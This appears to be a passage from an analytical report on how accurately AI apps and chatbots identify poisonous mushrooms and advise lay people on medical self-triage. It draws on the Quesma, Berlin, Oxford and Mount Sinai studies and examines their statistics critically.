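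Quesma also counted how often a model's first answer for a poisonous mushroom was the name of an edible one. For the two most accurate models the figure was around 12%, and for a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, it was over a third. One model looked safe only because it so often declined to guess. The dangerous mistakes followed a pattern, as these results across the models show:

| Poisonous species | Named correctly | Given an edible species' name | Examples of those names |
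|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 46% | 17% | Grisette, ochre brittlegill |
| Funeral bell | 39% | 23% | Sheathed woodtuft, velvet shank |
| Fool's funnel | 30% | 49% | The miller, field mushroom |
| Splendid webcap | 16% | 27% | Chanterelle, American slippery jack |
| Fatal dapperling | 5% | 32% | White dapperling, fairy ring champignon |

Human foragers also confuse webcaps with chanterelles, sometimes fatally. A chatbot is therefore least useful as a second opinion on some of the mushrooms that people misidentify.

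In a follow-up test, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of 19 poisonous species and asked the open-ended question "What mushroom is that?" The models identified the species no more accurately than before, but nearly all their answers advised against eating the mushroom. Only one of the 3,240 answers named an edible species and gave no warning. In that answer, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which can kill, as a shiitake, and added that cooks in Asia prize shiitake with such cracked caps.

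These warnings are reassuring about chatbots, but less so about apps built on the same models, because a developer who asks a model for only a species name gets no warning and has to add one. Every photograph in the test showed a poisonous species, so the test did not measure whether a correctly identified chanterelle gets the same warning. If it does, the warning is good general advice but does not help the forager tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

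A request for more evidence might better distinguish wrong guesses from right ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers included a request, such as for another photograph or details of the habitat, in 81% of cases when the guess was wrong and 32% when it was right. A request was therefore a useful warning, but a forager who took its absence as a good sign would have missed about a fifth of the wrong guesses. GPT-6 Astra's answers included a request every time the guess was wrong and 88% of the time it was right. Its requests were therefore weak evidence of a wrong guess, but every guess without one was right. Quesma preferred Astra's behaviour, which seems correct when the decision is whether to eat a mushroom.

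### The French autumn of 2026

SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025) describes a man in Japan who went to hospital after a mistake similar to the one in Guizhou. Readers asked why he had trusted an AI that could not decide between shiitake and oyster mushroom. Both are edible, so the uncertainty could easily have seemed harmless to someone planning dinner, and a list of candidates does not help if it leaves out the poisonous one.

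Single cases show that such poisonings happen, but not how many there are. The best-known attempt to see a wider effect comes from France. Poison centres there received reports of nearly 500 mushroom poisonings in September 2026 and more than 200 in the first weeks of October, according to *Mushroom picking* (Service Public, 2026), an official advice page that cites ANSES, the national agency for food and health safety. *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre* (Landais, 2026) gave the combined total on 21 October. In the south-western region of Nouvelle-Aquitaine, the Bordeaux poison centre counted 211 cases in October, up from 74 a year earlier.

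Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, reported that French poisoning specialists suspected AI. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, blamed the rise in poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine directly on careless use of digital tools, but did not report how many cases involved them. The official page is more careful, stating that in some cases the centres found that an app had given a wrong identification and so contributed to the confusion.

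A link to apps in "some cases" is not enough to explain the increase. If apps alone explained the rise in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, they would have had to cause at least 137 of the 211 poisonings, or about two in three. Mushroom numbers also vary greatly with the weather, and a good season brings out more foragers, who pick more of everything. Apps were also in circulation before this surge. Three of them already had over a million downloads each in 2021, and Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Hausse des intoxications avec les champignons*, reported that people were blaming apps, among other causes, for rising cases a year before the surge. Chatbot use may have grown quickly since then, so a large effect is possible, but the poisoning counts cannot establish it.

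The centres record cases while answering emergency telephone calls, according to Anses' *Toxicovigilance Rapport d'activité 2025*, so their figures depend on how many people call as well as how many fall ill. Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026) reports that AI answers have been prompting anxious people to call. The counts also leave out anyone who threw away a poisonous mushroom because an app had correctly identified it.

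Poison centres could ask every caller whether they had used an app and what species it had named. Researchers would also need to ask foragers who did not fall ill the same questions. If 40% of both groups had used an app, there would be little reason to blame the apps. A higher figure among the poisoned would not by itself show that apps were to blame, since beginners probably use apps more than experienced foragers do and would make more mistakes even without them.

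### How accurate an app must be before its user can eat

The best tools are still better than beginners at identifying mushrooms. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills* (2026), lay people in Germany identified an average of 16.7% of 12 local species and correctly judged the edibility of 36%. But a forager can also leave the mushroom alone, so relying on an app has to be better than doing that, not just better than guessing.

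Suppose a mushroom meal is worth B to the forager, a poisoning costs C, and the chance that the mushroom is poisonous is p. Leaving it brings neither gain nor loss, so eating it makes sense only if

(1 − p) × B > p × C

which is the same as

p < B ÷ (B + C)

If a poisoning is 10,000 times as bad as a meal is good, eating a mushroom is worth the risk only if the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. In the earlier example of 1,000 finds, 1.2% of the mushrooms that the app cleared were poisonous, about 120 times that limit.

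The app cleared 810 of the 900 edible finds. If it also cleared m of the 100 poisonous ones, the chance that a cleared mushroom is poisonous would be m ÷ (810 + m), which is below the limit only if m is less than 0.081. The app could therefore miss no more than about one in 1,230 poisonous mushrooms, a sensitivity of over 99.9%. If a poisoning is only 1,000 times as bad as a meal is good, m can be ten times as large, and the required sensitivity falls to about 99.2%.

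The requirement also depends on how common poisonous finds are. With the same 90% specificity:

| Share of finds that are poisonous | Sensitivity needed if C = 1,000 B | Sensitivity needed if C = 10,000 B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.1% | 99.1% |
| 10% | 99.2% | 99.92% |
| 50% | 99.91% | 99.99% |

A good classifier could achieve the top left figure. But a forager does not know which row applies, and people probably photograph the mushrooms they are unsure about, in which case a lower row would apply.

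The right value for C is debatable. *Unreliable AI Tools Generate Mushroom Misinformation*, by Claypool of the American consumer group Public Citizen, cites 133,700 mushroom poisonings in the United States between 1999 and 2019. About 700 caused significant harm and 52 people died. If a forager values their life at a million mushroom meals, the deaths alone make C about 390 meals for an average poisoning. That is probably too low for someone who eats a plateful, because many poisonings may involve small children who had only a nibble. Nearly half of the mushroom calls to Victoria's poisons centre in 2025 involved children under five, and the American data may be similar. Even 1,000 is far too low for a death cap, since Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety warns that a single one can kill.

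The most accurate chatbots gave an edible name to about 12% of poisonous mushrooms, which would be 12 of the 100 poisonous finds in the example. Even if a chatbot correctly cleared all 900 edible finds, 1.3% of the mushrooms it cleared would be poisonous. That is 13 times the limit for the lower value of C and 130 times the limit for the higher one. The mix of species in a real wood would change these figures, but the poisonous share would have to fall by a factor of about 13 to meet even the looser limit.

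A maker would also struggle to prove a claim of 99.92%. The app would have to catch every poisonous mushroom in about 3,700 photographs of them to establish such a low miss rate with 95% confidence. Even proving the 99.2% target would take about 370 photographs, slightly more than Quesma used in its chat test. The limit also applies to the whole meal. If a stew contains ten mushrooms that the original app cleared, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one is poisonous is about 11.5%.

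A warning that a mushroom is poisonous, by contrast, is worth following even if 99 out of 100 such warnings are false alarms, because a 1% chance of poison is still far above the acceptable limit. The sensible policy is therefore to reject any mushroom that an app or chatbot calls poisonous, and never to rely on one to decide that a mushroom is edible.

For a beginner with no other evidence, the policy means eating nothing, so the app doesn't change their decision. The app is more useful to someone who already knows the mushroom. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, an all-clear cuts the odds of poison by a factor of nine, so it could bring a forager under the 0.01% limit if their own knowledge had already put the risk below about 0.09%. This assumes that the app and the forager don't make the same mistakes, but the confusion of webcaps with chanterelles suggests that they do.

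### What to show instead of "edible"

If no one should eat a mushroom because an app calls it "edible", the simplest response is to remove the word. An app could report that a mushroom is poisonous, or that it cannot establish whether it is safe. This might also help people who have already eaten a poisonous mushroom. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), a medical review, warns that false reassurance from apps can delay people in seeking care, and symptoms of poisoning can take more than 12 hours to appear.

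But withholding edibility information achieves little on its own, because users can infer edibility from the name. Anyone who sees "chanterelle" on the screen knows that people eat chanterelles. The chatbot that called a brown roll-rim a shiitake implied that it was edible without using the word. Users may also take the absence of a warning to mean that a mushroom is safe unless the app tells them otherwise. App makers also have a commercial reason to provide edibility information. The App Store page for *Picture Mushroom* advertises information on toxicity and guidance on what kind of mushrooms to pick and where to find them.

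A better option is to show the poisonous lookalikes first. If an app matched a photograph to a chanterelle, it would show the webcap and the features that separate the two before giving its best match. The forager would first have to look for a reason not to eat the mushroom. Since the dangerous confusions follow a pattern, an app maker could compile a list of lookalike pairs from test results like Quesma's. Showing the poisonous species first would also reduce the risk that a picture of an edible lookalike makes a wrong answer more convincing, as with the Linz app's similar photographs.

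A list of lookalikes would not remove the risk. The forager still has to see the difference, and the German results suggest that most lay people would find that hard. If the feature that matters is the volva, the app also has to tell them to dig up the base. The list can also fail if the app's first guess is so far off that the real species is not on it. A forager told "shiitake" might see a list of shiitake lookalikes that does not include the brown roll-rim.

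Sending the user to an expert avoids these difficulties because an expert can handle the mushroom, smell it and examine its base. In France, some pharmacists and the local mycology associations do this. Seeing an expert can be slow and inconvenient, however. Not every pharmacist can identify mushrooms, Service Public advises eating them within two days of picking, and a forager who finishes in the evening may not want to wait. An app could help by listing who nearby will check a harvest, and by reminding the user to keep each species separate and bring the whole mushroom. Of the three designs, only this one adds evidence that the photograph lacks, so it should be the default whenever someone intends to eat what they have found. Showing lookalikes is most useful for persuading people to see an expert.

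### Official advice and the case for learning

The authorities disagree about foraging more than about apps. In France, ANSES tells people not to eat mushrooms identified only with a phone app, because the risk of error is high, and to have any doubtful find checked. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux poison centre, wants people to stop using apps to approve a harvest. Victoria's health department warns against picking wild mushrooms anywhere in the state and says that no home test can separate edible from poisonous ones. Hong Kong's food safety centre also tells people not to pick wild mushrooms to eat. The French advice seems more realistic in a country where many people will forage anyway, since it tells them to get doubtful finds checked.

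ANSES recommends that foragers use their phones to photograph their harvest before cooking it, because the picture can help doctors choose a treatment if someone falls ill.

Apps are still reasonable to use out of curiosity. If a walker only wants to know what is growing beside the path, a wrong name does almost no harm, and a tool that is right 64% of the time is well worth having. The medical review accepts apps as educational aids, and Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk* (2024) calls some AI tools useful to foragers and naturalists who use them responsibly. Quesma's tester would not trust a chatbot to judge what is safe to eat, but built an app on Gemini 3.7 Flash to memorise local plants.

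Someone who learns mushrooms from an app that confuses webcaps with chanterelles could pick up the same confusion, as users of the dengue-prone tool picked up its bias, and later go foraging and eat a webcap without consulting the app. Learners therefore need someone to correct mistaken identifications. Public Citizen describes one such arrangement, in which the Fungal Diversity Survey works with iNaturalist, a platform for sharing wildlife sightings, to document and verify mushroom finds, sometimes by DNA analysis.

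## A symptom checker and ChatGPT compared in a Berlin trial

A forager who doubts a mushroom can leave it and lose almost nothing. Someone with a new pain has no such default, because an illness may get worse at home, while a needless trip to the emergency room wastes hours and takes staff away from sicker people. Self-triage is a lay person's decision whether to treat symptoms at home, see a doctor or seek emergency care. Under-triage means choosing less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means choosing more.

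Symptom checkers are apps that ask about symptoms and recommend how urgently to seek care. People now also ask chatbots for this advice. Most studies of these tools test only whether the advice is right, but *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it improves people's decisions. Ergonomists at the Technical University of Berlin ran the trial.

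### Real cases, judged twice

In March 2024, 600 people in Germany with no professional medical training each read about one case online. They chose between emergency care (calling an ambulance or going to the emergency room), contacting a doctor, and treating the symptoms themselves. They then saw a results screen from either Ada, a symptom checker, or ChatGPT, assigned at random, and chose again. The survey took about four minutes and paid €0.53, plus €0.06 if the final choice was right.

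The trial's cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe their symptoms and ask doctors for advice. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took 45 posts from it, and two physicians agreed on the right level of care for each. Kopka and Feufel (2024), in *Statistical refinement of patient-centered case vignettes for digital health research*, then cut the set to 27. They dropped cases that people who did well on the others tended to get wrong, and kept those that best predicted a person's overall score. The right answers are therefore doctors' judgements of written descriptions, unconfirmed by examination or follow-up.

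The research team ran the tools and showed participants the results. Three team members separately entered each case into Ada, and participants saw the majority result. For ChatGPT, the team pasted each case into a fixed question asking how urgent it was and whether to see a doctor. So everyone with the same case and tool saw the same advice, which makes the tools easier to compare but leaves out the mistakes people make when they describe symptoms or talk to a chatbot. The ChatGPT answers came from the version available in March 2024.

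### Where the difference arose

With Ada, the share of right decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. With ChatGPT it hardly changed, going from 54.8% to 54.2%. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of right answers:

| Right level of care | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 14 of 22 (64%) | 18 (82%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 20 (91%) |
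| A doctor, but no emergency | 130 of 157 (83%) | 131 (83%) | 129 of 154 (84%) | 132 (86%) |
| Self-care | 16 of 122 (13%) | 45 (37%) | 20 of 123 (16%) | 10 (8%) |
| All cases | 160 of 301 (53%) | 194 (64%) | 164 of 299 (55%) | 162 (54%) |

Of the 34 additional right answers with Ada, 29 were in self-care cases. ChatGPT's overall score barely changed because participants gave eight more right answers in cases that needed care and ten fewer in self-care cases. Only the self-care changes were statistically significant. For both tools, the apparently large improvement in emergencies is based on only 22 people per group and two different cases.

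ChatGPT mostly made people more cautious. Of the 50 people who changed their answer after seeing its advice, 39 chose more urgent care. With Ada, 48 of the 80 who changed chose less urgent care. ChatGPT could still be useful despite its unchanged accuracy score, because recognising five more emergencies would justify ten more needless visits, if a larger trial confirmed the result. But Ada's users recognised four more emergencies without that increase in needless visits.

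The size of Ada's benefit also depends on the mix of cases. Self-care cases made up about 41% of the judgements in its group but 29% of the original 45 cases, which the researchers had chosen to resemble what people look up online. With the original mix, the same results would give a gain of about eight percentage points instead of eleven, and ChatGPT's effect would still be close to zero.

### Counts that do not fit

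Kopka and colleagues also report how people responded to right and wrong advice, which would give the two reliance scores used in the hotel-review experiment. When people were right at first and Ada was wrong, 21 of 29 (72%) kept their answer. When they were wrong and Ada was right, 63 of 170 (37%) switched to the right answer. In the same situations with ChatGPT, 22 of 36 (61%) kept their right answer and 38 of 52 switched to the right one. The paper prints this last figure as 57%, but 38 of 52 is 73%.

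Some of these figures must be mistaken. Only about 141 people in the Ada group were wrong at first, so the number of them who received correct advice cannot be 170. Also, 38 of 52 is 73%, not 57%.

The reported numbers of people who switched are doubtful too. In the Ada group, 80 people changed their answer and the number of right answers rose by 34. That allows at most 57 switches from wrong to right, with the other 23 from right to wrong, but the paper reports 63. For the ChatGPT group, the same calculation allows at most 24 switches to the right answer, but the paper reports 38.

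The accuracy figures are consistent with each other, so they allow a rougher but safer estimate. Of the 141 people who started out wrong before seeing Ada's advice, between 34 and 57 (24% to 40%) ended up right. With ChatGPT, between 8 and 24 of 135 did (6% to 18%). These percentages include people who received wrong advice, so they are not reliance scores. Even with Ada, the better tool, most people who started out wrong were still wrong at the end.

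Kopka and colleagues conclude that lay people can compensate for wrong recommendations. That conclusion depends on the doubtful counts, so it is much less certain than the finding that Ada improved decisions. The data are public, and a reanalysis could settle whether the conclusion holds.

### How people use the advice

The researchers also interviewed 24 people to find out how people reach these decisions. Each participant used Ada or ChatGPT on one of the cases while thinking aloud. The interviewers recruited family, friends and acquaintances, and 17 of the 24 had a university degree, so the interviews can suggest why people accept or reject advice, but not how often they do.

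From the interviews, Kopka and colleagues developed a stage model of self-triage, adapted from a model of how physicians reach a diagnosis:

1. A person notices symptoms. If they recognise them or feel sure what to do, they decide at once without consulting anything.
2. If they are unsure, they enter the symptoms into a tool, which supplies more information and narrows down the possibilities.
3. They compare the result with their own knowledge and experience, and accept it if it fits.
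4. If it conflicts, they weigh it against what they know, look for more information, or give up and see a doctor, often urgently.

One interviewee thought a case was probably water retention and would not have consulted the internet or an AI about it if the interview had not required it. ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first, which confused the interviewee, who had been fairly sure that the case was not urgent. Another interviewee accepted advice on self-care because similar remedies had worked before. A third, given many possible diagnoses, wanted to see a doctor as soon as possible, "before I go crazy".

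In this model, the tool gathers and analyzes most of the information and the person makes the decision, as engineering psychologists often recommend for trained operators. But a lay person has only a few past illnesses to compare with a list of diagnoses, and it is reasonable to see a doctor when the comparison is too difficult. A match between the advice and the person's experience is also weak confirmation if the person and the tool have made the same mistake, as foragers and apps can.

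The model fits the ChatGPT results well. Some people who would rightly have stayed at home changed their minds when ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor. The model fits the Ada results less well, because conflicting advice often led people to choose less urgent care. One possible reason is that people trusted Ada more. Some interviewees assumed its data was reliable because it was an approved medical device, and liked its estimates of how many people with such symptoms have a given condition. Opinions of ChatGPT varied. One person found its answer generic, while another compared using it to talking to a real person. The trial did not measure trust, so it cannot test this explanation.

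The trial also could not test the model's first step, because everyone had to look at the advice, including people who would never have asked for it.

### Certain and wrong

Studies of unaided lay people suggest that this first step matters a great deal. Schmieding, Mörgeli and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, asked 91 Americans to judge 45 fictitious cases, with 15 at each level of urgency. On average they got 60.9% right. Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022), in *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, reanalysed the answers as two yes-or-no decisions:

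| Decision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case need emergency care? | 67.5% | 89.6% |
| Does the case need any professional care? | 90.5% | 46.7% |

People sent more than half of the self-care cases to a professional and missed about a third of the emergencies. These rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 1.7 for recognising emergencies and 1.2 for recognising a need for any care, so emergencies were easier to recognise. But people wanted stronger evidence before choosing the emergency room than before choosing a doctor.

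The evidence for overcaution is stronger than the evidence for missed emergencies. Kopka and colleagues gave the Reddit cases to 198 lay people, who recognised 79% of emergencies but only 35% of self-care cases. However, the set had just two emergencies, too few to show that people are good at recognising them.

Participants in the American study also said how certain they were of each answer. They were rather or very certain in 83% of their judgements, and 62.5% of those were right, compared with 52.9% of the uncertain ones. They were certain when they made 1,267 of their 1,603 errors (79%), mainly because they were certain most of the time. Doubt is therefore a poor signal for when to seek advice.

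If these people had consulted an aid only when they were uncertain, they would have asked about 714 of the 4,095 judgements. Even if the aid had always been right and they had always followed its advice, their accuracy would have risen only from 61% to 69%. They were also certain when they made three-quarters of their under-triage errors, the errors most likely to cause harm.

This is under-reliance that the usual scores miss, because people who never ask for advice cannot reject it. A more accurate app would not help them, and neither would telling people to use a symptom checker "if in doubt", because they are not in doubt. A rule tied to a symptom, such as always checking new chest pain, would not depend on doubt. People may feel less certain about their own chest pain than about a stranger's on a screen, so the real share of confident errors could be lower.

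### Apps, language models and lay people

An aid that people do consult can help only if it is good at the decisions they find hard. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found these average accuracies:

| Right level of care | Symptom checkers | Language models | Lay people |
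|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| A doctor, but no emergency | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models' 94.1% overstates how well they judged cases, because a tool that told everyone to see a doctor would score 100% on that row and zero on the others. The models' low score for self-care suggests that they sent almost everyone without an obvious emergency to a doctor. That low score also explains why ChatGPT could not help the Berlin participants with the self-care cases, where the participants made most of their mistakes.

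Average results for symptom checkers hide a wide range, from 11.5% to 90.0% for individual apps. The Berlin team chose Ada because it had been among the best in earlier tests, so other apps may not offer the same benefit. In the comparison by Schmieding and colleagues, most participants did better than ten of the 15 symptom checkers. The apps sent 25% of self-care cases to emergency care, compared with 4% for lay people. All these figures are approximate because 17 of the 19 studies in the review had a high or unclear risk of bias, often from using clear-cut fictitious cases.

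Newer versions of ChatGPT did not solve the problem, at least up to January 2026. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models ten times on each of the 45 Reddit cases. The most accurate, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and later models were no better overall. GPT-5.2, the newest tested, recommended self-care in at most 1% of the cases where it was appropriate.

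Another model, o4-mini-high, recognised 48% of self-care cases, more than lay people did, but it also recommended self-care in 14% of the cases that needed a professional. Much of its advantage may therefore come from recommending self-care more readily. For 20 of the 45 cases, it was right in some of the ten runs and wrong in others, an inconsistency that someone who asks only once cannot notice.

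### Patients with symptoms of their own

The Berlin participants judged other people's symptoms, and nobody had to act on the answer. In *From Advice to Action*, Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada for their own symptoms through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. Before and after seeing Ada's report, patients said what they planned to do. The researchers then used medical records and a survey to find out what roughly half of them did.

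A third of patients changed their plans immediately after reading the report, but the plans improved only slightly. Among patients who did not go to an emergency department, the share whose plans a panel of doctors considered appropriate rose from 30.0% to 35.3%. Their eventual actions were appropriate in 64.4% of cases.

Most of the improvement therefore came after patients had read the advice and stated their new plans. The app then offered them links to services such as video consultations and same-day appointments. Only 45% of patients ended up at the level of care they had chosen after reading the report. Ease of booking may have influenced them more than Ada's recommendation did, and some symptoms will have changed in the meantime. The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these effects. Several of its authors worked for Ada.

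The share of patients planning to manage symptoms at home stayed at 7.2%, although self-care was where Ada had helped most in Berlin. The difference is probably partly because patients had to share their report with a CUF doctor to enter the study, which someone planning to stay at home has little reason to do. Among all the app's users who completed an assessment, the share planning to manage symptoms at home rose from 13.7% to 16.9%.

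Patients may not follow correct advice even when they agree with it. Two patients, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected wrist fracture, planned to go to an emergency department, and Ada recommended the same. One went to a primary care doctor instead and the other to a specialist. Because both had agreed with Ada, neither conflicting advice nor confidence in a different answer explains their choices.

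## Health chatbots in the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test

People who ask a chatbot for health advice have to describe their symptoms, which participants in the Berlin trial never had to do. The chatbot has little else to work with, so its advice depends on how well they describe them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when lay people describe symptoms to a chatbot.

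### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios for the Oxford-led trial and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

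Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part online, most of them judging two scenarios. For each scenario, they chose one of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Their list of conditions counted as right if it included at least one that four other doctors had listed for the scenario.

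The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People with a chatbot could send as many messages as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models to test them alone.

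| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | Up to 34.5% | Up to 34.5% | Up to 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right course of action | Up to 44.2% | Up to 44.2% | Up to 44.2% |

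The control group did at least as well without a chatbot. Judging by the reported test statistics, it chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, within two percentage points of every chatbot group. It also named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, significantly more often than the chatbot users did. With 600 answers per group, the trial could easily have missed a real five-point improvement in choosing the right course of action, but probably not one as large as the eleven-point gain with Ada in Berlin.

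In the Oxford trial, people who used a chatbot often chose the wrong care, but so did people who used a search engine. The trial therefore gives no evidence that switching from a search engine to a chatbot leads to worse choices of care. Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, went further than this evidence when she warned, in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous.

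Participants in all four Oxford groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough, whereas the Berlin participants mostly erred towards care that was too urgent. The cases probably explain the difference. Self-care was right for many of the Berlin cases, while the Oxford scenarios included a blood clot in the lung, pneumonia and the bleeding around the brain.

### Where the right answers went

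On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full scenario, and in about 69% when a user described it. This drop of about 26 percentage points came from what users told the chatbots or how the chatbots handled it. At most 34.5% of the users' final answers included a relevant condition, so in at least 34% of cases the chatbot named one but the user's answer left it out.

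Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see how this happened. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users added symptoms later in seven of those, sometimes because the model had asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

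Two people given the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden start is a classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so the detail should affect the answer, although Bean and colleagues treat the difference as inconsistency. GPT-4o was wrong to recommend rest without asking how the headache began. A severe headache with a stiff neck is a reason to seek urgent care, however it began.

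The chatbots made other mistakes that better descriptions would not have prevented. Two replies focused on an unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another conversation, the chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

The larger loss came after the chatbot had replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Users were therefore only slightly better at choosing between the suggestions than if they had picked at random, much like the people judging advice about hotel reviews. Part of this loss may come from the scoring, because listing an extra condition could raise a user's score but not lower it, and most people listed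 just one or two.

Lin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a commentary for family doctors, writes that chatbots diagnosed correctly 34% of the time. But 34% is how often users named a relevant condition, and the chatbots mentioned one about twice as often. Lin wants chatbots to ask better questions, which would help them get the information they need but wouldn't necessarily help users pick the right condition when a chatbot lists three.

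Some users managed the conversation well. One steered Llama 3 back to the right answer after it misread the symptoms, and another held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's replies could be. One person justified their choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

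Participants who used GPT-4o were also more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although their own decisions were no better. The researchers did not tell participants the right answers during the task, so a fluent but unhelpful conversation could still leave a good impression.

The usual reliance scores would miss part of this, because they treat the advice as fixed, whereas here it depended partly on the user's description. Someone who leaves out a symptom and then follows the resulting bad advice has over-relied. Telling them to trust the chatbot less might stop them from following that advice, but would not get them the advice a fuller description would have produced.

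### Simulated patients and exam questions

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so developers often use exam questions or simulated patients. Bean and colleagues checked whether either would have predicted their results. They first scored the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users handled the matching scenario correctly.

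The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructing it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the three chatbots. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the figures for real users.

The simulation also poorly predicted which scenarios real users would find difficult. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only two or three points higher on choosing a course of action, and no higher on identifying conditions. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. A developer who relied on this test would have overestimated how well people did and could have fixed the wrong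 scenarios.

The three models were at least a generation old when the trial was published, and newer ones may ask more questions or present their answers more clearly. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably do better on medical benchmarks but doubt that this will automatically help users. In their trial, Llama 3 was the best model at naming conditions on its own, yet its users did no better than users of the other two models.

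### ChatGPT Health and the 960 answers

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced a dedicated health section of ChatGPT, to which users can connect their health data (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, began testing its advice. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used written cases rather than human users, so its results concern only the advice.

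The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added findings such as blood tests, heart rate and oxygen level. They varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether barriers such as a lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach. This produced 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers. They instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four levels of urgency, even if it would normally ask questions first.

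Three physicians set the right answers using clinical guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The figures that drew most attention come from the other half, which had one right answer each:

| Right level of urgency | Answers | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
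| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, and more care than necessary in 65% of the cases that needed no doctor. But the 64 emergency answers came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 emergency errors. When the researchers later added a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart, the chatbot recommended the emergency room in all 128 answers.

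Across all six scenarios, the error rate is 17% instead of 52%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot would fail real patients, because both depend on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose to include. The 16 variants add little evidence because, as a journal reviewer noted in the peer review file, variations that hardly affect the answer do not amount to hundreds of separate tests.

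The over-triage figure has a similarly narrow basis, as it comes from four scenarios: a sore throat, harmless palpitations, blood in the urine after exercise, and rectal bleeding in a young adult. The chatbot recommended too much care in 22 of 64 answers when it was given test results and other findings, and in 61 of 64 when it was not. Few people at home have such findings, so the second figure is closer to what a lay user would get.

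In all 33 emergencies that the chatbot missed, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, never staying at home. Between 14% and 21% of the answers with that advice concerned an emergency, depending on how the over-triaged cases were distributed. The share would be different among real patients, but a worried person would have little reason to question advice to see a doctor tomorrow, because it sounds cautious.

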